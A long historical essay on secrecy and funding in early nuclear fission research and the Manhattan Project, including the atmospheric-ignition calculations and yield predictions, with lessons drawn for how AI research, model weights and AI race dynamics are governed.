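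*Nature* printed the French team's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, and physicists at Columbia had estimated two. At 3.5 neutrons per fission, 29% of the neutrons would have to split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction, compared with 40% at 2.5, so the French error made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Within days, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office, and Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and the War Office started a project straight afterwards. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government.

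Weart and MIRI both hold that the French publication set off several national programmes. It probably did determine when they began, but withholding it would not have delayed them for long, because American reporters were already writing about explosive chain reactions.

### Graphite, plutonium and a review panel

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, mostly kept publishing. Szilard urged the US government's new uranium committee to impose some secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists, who had careers to make, for the papers they withheld. In April 1940 an admiral attending one of the committee's meetings told him that the scientists could censor themselves. Szilard had already held back his own long paper on reactor design.

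Fermi and Herbert Anderson had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a practical moderator for a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had ruled against secrecy a year earlier, changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi did.

In late May Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, sent Szilard a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. Turner saw a way to get energy from the common kind of uranium, but Szilard realized the new element could be used to make a bomb without enriching uranium, and he persuaded Turner to delay publication.

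Three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on neptunium, the element just before plutonium in Turner's sequence. Neither man had noticed any connection with bombs. Voluntary restraint misses cases like this, because people do not withhold results they think are harmless.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Academy of Sciences committee to ask journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His panel cleared the harmless ones, passed the sensitive ones to a short list of readers and promised to publish them eventually under their original dates. Within weeks it covered all American research on fission, without government help. As the German army overran France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan and Abelson worked, told Breit that he would have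 opposed such a scheme six months earlier. The panel caught work that Szilard's personal appeals might have missed. A review in Inference recounts that the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* that winter, and that the details stayed out of print until after the war.

### What secrecy did to the German programme

German physicists thought of using graphite without Fermi's help. In autumn 1939, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Werner Heisenberg was already comparing it with heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen then measured carbon's absorption and got a value that was much too high, perhaps because their graphite was impure. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks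 publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The Germans made the mistake about graphite themselves, however, so American secrecy could only keep a correction from them. Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. They would have been less likely to miss a paper with Fermi's name on it, so secrecy may still have helped, but nobody can be confident that it was decisive. The case for withholding Turner's paper is weaker because, by Ord's dating, the Germans thought of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard.

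Germany also had problems that access to American journals could not have solved. Half of the nuclear physicists cited in its literature before 1933 had emigrated. Its reactor teams did not try the efficient design, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the moderator, until February 1945. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence of what it knew about Allied work, since officials may have had information and disbelieved it.

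Secrecy hurt the Allies too. Britain also dismissed graphite, following French physicists who had escaped there and were committed to heavy water, until the Americans corrected the error. Missing publications could also alert other countries to secret research. Ord reports that Soviet scientists inferred in 1940 that the United States was working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. In the best-known case, early in 1942, the physicist Georgii Flerov looked for foreign responses to one of his own discoveries, found that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin. Szilard drew a similar inference about Germany. In April 1940 he told Joliot-Curie that Germany was reportedly blocking publications on uranium and asked whether that changed his mind.

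### Judging Szilard, and Bohr's objection

Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes, but that this may have made little difference. Ord gives Szilard more credit on some points, especially for keeping the graphite result from Germany. Hatz presents Ord as more sceptical about secrecy than Grace, but Ord's scepticism comes from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated. Their assessments of Szilard are close, and Grace's is safer because it does not depend on what German physicists would have done with one more paper. Wellerstein thinks Szilard's main legacy was the habit of reviewing papers for security, which the physicists had expected to be temporary but which the government and then the army took over.

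Niels Bohr objected to keeping fission research secret. When Szilard's group consulted him in spring 1939, he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought military experts would learn of anything important anyway. He also objected on principle because, according to Ord, he believed that the world's progress depended on a completely open science that stood above national disputes. He still went along with the plan and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. He later took his case for openness to governments.

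The graphite episode partly supports Bohr, since open publication would have corrected the British mistake much sooner. But it might also have corrected the German one, so his principle is hard to apply during a war, when one side needs the other's mistakes to go uncorrected.

### Publishing AI research and model weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses this history to argue for secrecy. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, opens with Szilard and Teller trying to win Bohr over to secrecy, then argues that AI laboratories are all but handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He wants the laboratories to protect their research and model weights from foreign states. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw the opposite lesson from the nuclear period, arguing that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations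 and the trust that cooperation needs.

The events of 1939 are a poor analogy for keeping AI research findings secret. Szilard needed two laboratories to keep one number secret, and he still failed. AI research involves thousands of people in companies and universities around the world, and much of its progress comes from small improvements in data, hardware and training methods. Withholding any one of these improvements would usually cause little delay. OpenAI tried something similar in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Two researchers at Brown University released their own version that August, and OpenAI published the original in November.

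When an AI company sells a new model, it also shows its rivals that such a model can be built, even if it doesn't disclose how. The physicists could keep the feasibility of a bomb secret. Ord considers this one of the most important secrets of the period, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might never work.

Breit's panel is a more useful precedent. A similar panel for AI would suit findings that are few, recognisable and clearly dangerous, such as a reliable way to get a model to help design a pathogen. Breit's promise to credit researchers from the date they submitted a paper would still matter to researchers today. The panel would need reviewers from outside the companies, because AI firms already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, and a firm protecting its lead may also want to hide evidence that its model is unsafe.

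Secrecy could protect an AI company's model weights for much longer than it protected the number of neutrons released per fission, provided that the company can keep thieves out. Any good laboratory could measure how carbon absorbs neutrons, but a rival cannot work out another company's weights by experiment and has to train its own model or steal them. Publishing weights is as irreversible as publishing Joliot-Curie's paper was, and it gives recipients a working system, whereas his readers still had years of engineering ahead of them.

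## The Manhattan Project: government money and wartime secrecy

While physicists argued about what to publish, Szilard was also trying to get the American government to pay for research. He helped Einstein draft the August 1939 letter warning Roosevelt about uranium bombs, which added that Germany seemed to be working on them too. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), a short official history from the US Energy Department, the Wall Street economist Alexander Sachs knew Roosevelt but did not get to see him about the letter until 11 October. Roosevelt worried about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning.

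### From a committee to an industry

Roosevelt began by setting up a committee chaired by Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the Army and the Navy. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account the government released in August 1945, the committee first met on 21 October, with Szilard, Teller and Sachs present, and sent the president a report dated 1 November with eight recommendations. The first grant was $6,000 for the experiments at Columbia. By Ord's count, the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years, under 1% of what it had spent by the end of the war.

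The British government moved faster, setting up a committee in spring 1940 to follow up Frisch and Peierls's calculation. Its code name, MAUD, came from a telegram about Bohr that mentioned a "Maud Ray Kent". British physicists suspected a hidden message. According to OSTI, Kent was identified only after the war, as the former governess of Bohr's children.

In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. It would have to use fast neutrons, straight from fission, because with slowed neutrons the metal would blow apart before much of it had split. Ord says the Americans had not considered a fast-neutron bomb until the British told them, while Gosling writes that they already knew in 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons. Either way, the report gave them a worked-out plan. OSTI attributes the report's influence to its authors' standing with Roosevelt, Vannevar Bush, who directed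 American war research, and Bush's colleague James Conant.

A plant that could make ten bombs a year was expected to cost $20 million, but Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. The low estimate may well have helped the project, since the true cost would have been much harder to approve in 1941.

Briggs had filed the British papers without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States that August, officially to discuss radar. His real task was to find out why nobody had replied, according to Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. He took the findings to Lawrence at Berkeley, who pressed the case in Washington. Ord treats the trip as a turning point, but Roosevelt would probably have heard about the report without Oliphant, because Bush and Conant had received a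 draft in July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. He left the main decisions to a very small group. According to the Nuclear Museum, it included Bush, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall. In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the project, and the project got priority for scarce materials. Over the next three years the United States spent more than 100 times as much on the bomb as in the previous three.

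### What the money bought

Most accounts of the project's cost go back to Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's 1962 history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reprints their figures. Hewlett was the commission's chief historian, and The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* reports that, by his own account, commission officials could modify what he wrote. The officials had no obvious reason to alter old construction costs.

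| Site or purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
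| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

About five-sixths of the money went to the two sites that made fissile material, while the more famous Los Alamos got 4%. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, argues from these figures that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. About 73% of the total went to plant rather than operations. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made a similar point when he told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein also argues that Germany failed to build a bomb because it never came close to industrial production, which mattered more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

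Scientists were scarcer than the budget suggests. Ord puts all the scientific work at only 8% of the cost, but no country could have found many more first-rate physicists during the war, and a good part of those in America had fled from Hitler.

Ord's own total, $1.83 billion up to August 1945, is slightly too high because it includes $76 million for modifying bombers and training their crews, which Brookings gives in 1996 dollars. That is less than $7 million in 1944 dollars, which brings the total down to about $1.76 billion. Atomic Archive gives $2.2 billion by the end of the war, which probably includes some spending from 1946.

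Ord makes a larger slip about the economy. He puts peak spending at about 0.4% of GDP in one place and at "about a two-thousandth", or 0.05%, in another. The first figure is right. He estimates that the whole project cost 0.75% of one year's GDP and that 51% of the spending fell in 1944, so that year's share was 0.51 × 0.75%, or 0.38%.

Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, or about one in every 1,100 people in the country, not counting several thousand military personnel. Around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, for a total of about 220,000 person-years, an average of a little over five months each. Even so, the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the war.

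### Why Groves paid for several methods at once

In 1942 nobody knew how to make bomb material in quantity. The electromagnetic method uses magnets to bend a stream of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more. Gosling writes that a single 1940 instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. According to OSTI, the MAUD report dismissed this method, along with centrifuges, plutonium and thermal diffusion, in which lighter molecules drift towards a hot surface. The British preferred gaseous diffusion, which involves pumping uranium gas through thousands of barriers with microscopic holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often.

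Groves built plants for all of these methods except the centrifuge. According to Ord, this was because the project was shorter of time than of money. If four methods each have an even chance of working in time, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The real methods were not fully independent, because they all needed uranium and competed for the same builders, but backing several still made total failure less likely.

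Fortunately, the Americans did not follow the British advice. The electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, and the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb came from Hanford. Gaseous diffusion was so troublesome that it supplied only partly enriched uranium during the war. Late in the war, the engineers realised that each method worked best at a different level of enrichment and started running them in series. The thermal diffusion plant, which cost only 1% of the budget, came first in the series.

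A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of metal into another. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that would set off the reaction too early in a gun. They had already been studying implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and they turned most of the laboratory over to it. Ord suspects they might have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen the problem, although the uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs.

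Some of the project's precautions turned out to be unnecessary. It built heavy water plants in case graphite proved a poor moderator, but graphite worked and the project hardly used them. Still, the plants were a cheap backup at $27 million, and the German programme, which relied on heavy water alone, had no alternative moderator.

Ord admires the scheduling that completed two such different bombs within three days of each other, but three days is the gap between the dates they were dropped. The plutonium design had already exploded in the New Mexico desert three weeks before Hiroshima, so the timing was less close than it looks.

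### What workers and Congress were told

Groves called compartmentalisation the heart of security. He meant that workers should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. Thousands of operators at Oak Ridge, many of them young women just out of school, spent their shifts keeping meter needles within marked limits without knowing that they were enriching uranium.

The physicist Richard Feynman's lecture *Los Alamos from Below* describes two problems caused by secrecy. Workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in amounts that could have started an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them what it was. Los Alamos had to send people to explain. Feynman also ran a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines. They finished three problems in nine months, then nine problems in three months after Oppenheimer got permission to tell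 them what the work was for. Feynman may have exaggerated, and the group was also improving its methods, so the ninefold gain should not be attributed entirely to candour. The uranium incident is more serious because a rule meant to protect the project nearly caused an accident.

The secrecy extended to the companies that did most of the work. The Army owned the plants and hired firms to build and run them: Union Carbide for gaseous diffusion, Tennessee Eastman for the electromagnetic plant, and DuPont for Hanford, for which it took a fee of one dollar. Groves recalled that DuPont's directors approved the company's contract without turning over the papers that lay face down in front of them. The government kept the rights to what the contractors and scientists invented, and Wellerstein notes that patent officers registered some 5,600 inventions.

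Groves and Stimson also hid the money. At first it came from funds the president controlled and from general Army budgets. By early 1944 the sums had grown too large to hide this way, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb, who got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. Senate leaders did the same that June. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, had asked about Hanford in 1943 and dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

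By May 1945, the secrecy had created a reason to use the bomb. Szilard went to see James Byrnes, an adviser to Truman, that month and recalled him saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason, and he is right, but officials who spend that much without asking Congress will always feel some pressure to produce a result. A secret government programme to build AI would create the same pressure.

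### Spies and a deleted sentence

Stalin's government knew about the project before most of Congress did. Ord reports that in September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists first saw it. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium. One Soviet estimate put the total intelligence collected at 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians often say this intelligence saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

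Compartmentalisation limits what a clerk or a machine operator can give away, but it could not keep the most important secrets from Klaus Fuchs. He was a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British scientists, and he needed those secrets for his work on implosion. Oppenheimer had also insisted on regular meetings where his scientists could discuss the whole design, because they solved problems faster that way. Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, independently gave Moscow descriptions of the implosion bomb.

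Soviet recruiters seldom offered such people money. They appealed to the good of the world, and the Soviet Union was then an American ally receiving vast aid from the US government. An AI company that screened its staff only for debts and foreign payments would have hired most of these people.

As the war was ending, Groves released a good deal of information about the project. He expected the scientists to talk when they went home, so he had the physicist Henry Smyth write a report setting out what they could discuss. Anyone who revealed more could face prosecution. The Army released the report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. In his preface, Smyth admits that secrecy affected both its content and its emphasis. Wellerstein explains that the report concentrated on physics because physicists everywhere already knew most of it, and left out the chemistry, metallurgy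 and engineering. He thinks this is one reason people still remember the bomb as a triumph of theory.

The first release of the Smyth Report mistakenly included a sentence about the poisoning of reactors, in which a fission product absorbs so many neutrons that the reaction can stop. The Army removed the sentence from the second release. In the following months, according to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important. Developers who publish safety reports on AI models could also draw attention to a dangerous detail by deleting it, and software can now compare two versions in seconds. A reviewer who finds such a detail after publication may do better to leave it in.

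### The scientists who objected

Scientists had no official say in what the bomb was for. When Bush gave Roosevelt the MAUD findings in 1941, he mentioned that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want American scientists to do the same, and Bush told them to leave policy alone. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because some of the best early thinking about the bomb came from the people building it, while politicians spent little time thinking about it.

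In June 1945 a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Its chairman was James Franck, a German refugee who had won the Nobel Prize in physics. The Franck Report predicted that other countries would have their own bombs within a few years, whatever the United States kept secret. It also argued that if the United States used the bomb without warning, it would lose the trust it needed for an agreement on international control. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, with observers from other nations.

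Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, and there is no good evidence that Truman read it. Stimson's advisers did ask four senior scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, about a demonstration. They answered on 16 June that they could not think of one likely to end the war.

Szilard and 69 others then signed a petition, dated 17 July, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and refused them, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. According to the better documented account, the petition went up through the Army and Groves held it until 1 August, while Truman was in Germany. Ord instead blames Byrnes for stopping it. After the war, the Army refused to let Szilard publish the petition. Ord also says that Groves fired many of the signers.

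AI employees had a much easier time making a public statement in July 2026 than Manhattan Project scientists had under wartime secrecy. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. A copy of the list from that day, posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI itself issued a statement in support, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

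Employers could support the 2026 signatories' request partly because it asks for less than Szilard's did. Szilard wanted the president to decide within weeks to hold back a finished weapon, whereas the 2026 signatories want the means to slow down later if the need arises. A company can agree to that without delaying anything. Even so, not all the signatories were comfortable about signing, and 267 of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

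The two groups' requests also differed in whether one decision-maker could grant them. Truman could have granted Szilard's request on his own authority, since nobody else had a bomb. No AI company can grant the 2026 request alone, because its competitors would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes this point in its headline and reports that OpenAI had paused its model training after the attack on Hugging Face. One company can therefore stop for a while, but a lasting slowdown would need the cooperation that the signers asked Washington to arrange.

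### A race against a programme that had stopped

Manhattan Project scientists also believed they had a competitor. Frisch later said he kept working because the idea of a bomb was fairly obvious and some Germans had probably had it too. But the German authorities decided in June 1942 not to attempt a full bomb programme. Their physicists thought a weapon would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country was short of labour and materials. Small-scale research continued, but it never produced a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

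The Americans did not know this. Gosling writes that their fears ended in late 1944, when a mission called Alsos, which followed the advancing armies through Europe, seized German scientific papers. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard around then that there was no German bomb to deter, and left. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. The others kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

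The project always had purposes beyond deterring Hitler. In May 1943 the committee that supervised Groves discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* describes a distinct shift in late 1942 from research to building a weapon. It suggests that officials sometimes stressed the continuity between the two because the fear of the Nazis was easier to justify than what came later.

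Daniel Ellsberg, who helped plan for nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, compared this race in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American analysts then expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about forty.

People who worry about AI have drawn an argument from these two cases. In both, able and well-meaning experts called for a crash programme because they wrongly thought a tyrannical rival had one, so the main effect was to bring the danger forward. The bomb may have arrived as much as a decade early, since Congress would hardly have paid for such a programme in peacetime. A country that rushed to build very powerful AI because it wrongly believed a rival was doing so would make the same mistake, before anyone knew how to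 make such systems safe. On this argument, nobody should support a crash AI programme without strong evidence that the other side has begun one.

The usual defence of the Manhattan Project, that nobody in Washington could have been sure Germany would fail to build a bomb, is convincing for 1942. German physicists already knew that plutonium might make a bomb, and in April 1942 they showed that a test assembly produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Heisenberg recognised after the war that he could have used this result to ask for a far larger programme. Even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bombs surely justified spending two billion dollars. Einstein later regretted his letter to Roosevelt, but only because he then knew that the Germans had failed.

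The reply is weaker for the later years. Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States did so little spying on the German programme before 1944, even though they were willing to send saboteurs to destroy its heavy water. The two countries were uncertain about the programme partly because they had not tried very hard to find out. In 1943, fear that Germany would poison Allied food with radioactive material led some leading scientists to begin studying how to do it themselves. They dropped the idea after further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try it.

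Better information would not always have slowed the race to build the bomb. Ord points out that if the Germans had known in 1942 how far the Americans meant to go, they would very likely have expanded their own programme. Openness between rivals is therefore safest when neither is far ahead, or when they have already agreed on limits.

The Alsos mission ended the uncertainty about Germany's bomb program, but by then the Manhattan Project had spent well over half its money. If scientists and officials had decided in 1942 what they would do on learning that Germany had given up, others might have left the project along with Rotblat. A government that says it is in a race to build AI could decide before it starts what it would do if its rival gave up, and say how it plans to find out whether the rival is trying to build it at all.

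## Predicting an untested weapon: atmospheric ignition and explosive yield

Fear of a German bomb led the project's scientists to accept large risks, but in the summer of 1942 Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, a risk that even a race with Hitler could not have justified. Oppenheimer had gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how a fission bomb would behave. Teller was more interested in a bigger weapon, in which a fission explosion would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused into heavier ones and released energy. He noticed that the same heat would reach the surrounding air, which is mostly nitrogen. If nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough heat to fuse nearby nuclei, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

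Oppenheimer went to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, his superior and the head of the Chicago laboratory, about the risk of ignition. According to Nautilus, Compton drove him to a lake where nobody could overhear them. (In the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* he consults Einstein instead, which never happened.) By Compton's later account, they discussed the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air. Compton said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race.

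Hans Bethe, a member of the Berkeley group who later won a Nobel Prize for explaining how fusion powers stars, checked the idea. In a 1991 interview reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought his finding had soon convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer after Oppenheimer returned from Michigan. Ord explains that the reaction had seemed dangerous only because Teller began with very pessimistic assumptions.

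### Energy gained and energy lost

The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, so it may not match the reasoning the physicists relied on before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943.

A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Many of the quantities involved were unknown in 1946. Wherever the three physicists were unsure, they were cautious in Szilard's sense rather than Fermi's and chose the value that made ignition more likely.

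They began with the energy gained. Nitrogen nuclei carry seven positive charges each, so they repel one another strongly and rarely get close enough to fuse. In its most pessimistic version the report ignores this and assumes that every collision causes fusion, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The energy gained per nucleus per second is then

½ × *n* × *σ* × *v* × *Q*

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the target area that each nucleus presents to another (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), *v* is their average relative speed and *Q* is the energy from one fusion. The half avoids counting each collision twice. Physicists often express temperature as an energy, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature *v* is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, 6% of the speed of light, and the gain comes to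 about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

The air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to nearby electrons, which give off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation, when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away, according to Physics Today. The three physicists divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

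They found that the safety factor was above 1 at every temperature, but not always by much. In a comment that Horgan prints with the interview, Wellerstein puts its lowest value at about 1.6, which means fusion would replace only about 60% of the energy the air was losing.

A margin of 1.6 is small, but it applies to air hotter than a bomb could make it. Bethe (1946) estimated that the air around an atomic bomb reaches only about a million degrees, because the casing and other inert parts absorb much of the heat. Even at 20 million degrees, his figure for the centre of the sun, the most likely reactions in air or water would fall short of sustaining themselves by a factor of at least 10²⁶. According to the summary of LA-602 quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a dangerous bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then,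 light would take energy from the hot electrons it struck, draining the reaction further. This process is called inverse Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton, who had discovered the basic effect in 1923.

LA-602 ends less confidently than its summary suggests. The three physicists admitted a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called for more work. The government kept the report secret until 1973.

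In 1951, before the first full hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the atmospheric ignition calculation from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. The Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation in 1975 with measured reaction rates. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) in air that was far more reactive than real air. The fusion stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the bomb. Livermore physicists later calculated that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of at least 20 million megatons.

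### Three in a million

Compton's famous threshold comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to him. In the passage Inside Science quotes, Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck adds that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work continued.

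The number spread after Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe also said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. The figure also changed as people repeated it. Horgan gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of what Buck wrote.

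Bethe is probably right that nobody calculated the three-in-a-million figure. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow and gives no probability. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's, which makes Compton a poor witness to the result. It is also suspicious that the reported risk was just under the limit Compton had supposedly set. He may have used "three in a million" to mean "almost none".

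Bethe's later certainty deserves some suspicion too. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely". By 1976 he was calling it "impossible", and in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus he said he had not believed it "from the first minute". Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions about Trinity had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was defending the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to say this. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the concern that remained in 1945. Wellerstein doesn't accept all of Ellsberg's case that the scientists were more worried than they later admitted, but he agrees that they could not have just dismissed the idea at the time.

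On the morning of the test, Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. But when Conant saw the flash, he thought for an instant that it had.

The threshold would have been hard to defend even if a calculation had supported it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone who would have been born later. Nobody outside the project had agreed to that risk. Ord objects that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and that the scientists badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. He doubts that one country, let alone a few of its physicists, had the right to decide for everyone whether the checking had been thorough enough.

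### How far off the other predictions were

Atmospheric ignition was one of several things the physicists had to predict about a device nobody had built. They could check their other predictions afterwards, and many were badly wrong.

| Prediction | Forecast | Later value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mass of uranium-235, bare sphere (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) | "A pound or two" | About 50 kg | 55 to 110 times too low |
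| Uranium-235 in one bomb (MAUD report, 1941) | 10 kg | About 51 kg in the Hiroshima bomb | 5 times too low |
| Yield of a uranium bomb (MAUD report, 1941) | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons | 3.6 times too low |
| Yield of the Trinity test (Oppenheimer's guess, 1945) | 300 tons | About 21,000 tons | 70 times too low |
| Yield of the Trinity test (Teller's guess, 1945) | 45,000 tons | About 21,000 tons | 2 times too high |
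| Yield of the Castle Bravo test (1954) | 5 to 6 million tons | 15 million tons | 2.5 to 3 times too low |

Some of these errors look worse than they were. Critical mass depends on the cube of the radius, so an error of only about a factor of four in the radius was enough to make Frisch and Peierls's mass estimate wrong by a factor of about 70. The MAUD report's figure for the uranium in a bomb was better than the table suggests, because the Hiroshima bomb contained more than twice the critical mass for its design. The report's predicted yield per kilogram was also fairly accurate.

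In Paris in May 1939, Francis Perrin had estimated the critical mass at 44 tons for a bare sphere, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons. Ord presents this as a figure for uranium-235, but Perrin was almost certainly calculating for natural uranium. If so, Frisch and Peierls's estimate the next year was so much lower because it was for a different material. An official who read only Perrin's estimate would have concluded that no aircraft could ever carry an atomic bomb.

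The Trinity guesses come from a betting pool at Los Alamos. Teller's was 150 times Oppenheimer's, although both men had been studying bomb designs since 1942 and the test was only days away. Rabi won with 18,000 tons, reportedly because he arrived late and it was the only number left. The guesses varied so much largely because of doubt about whether the implosion would work properly. Bethe told Horgan that his worry that morning was the initiator he had helped design, a small device that supplied the first neutrons.

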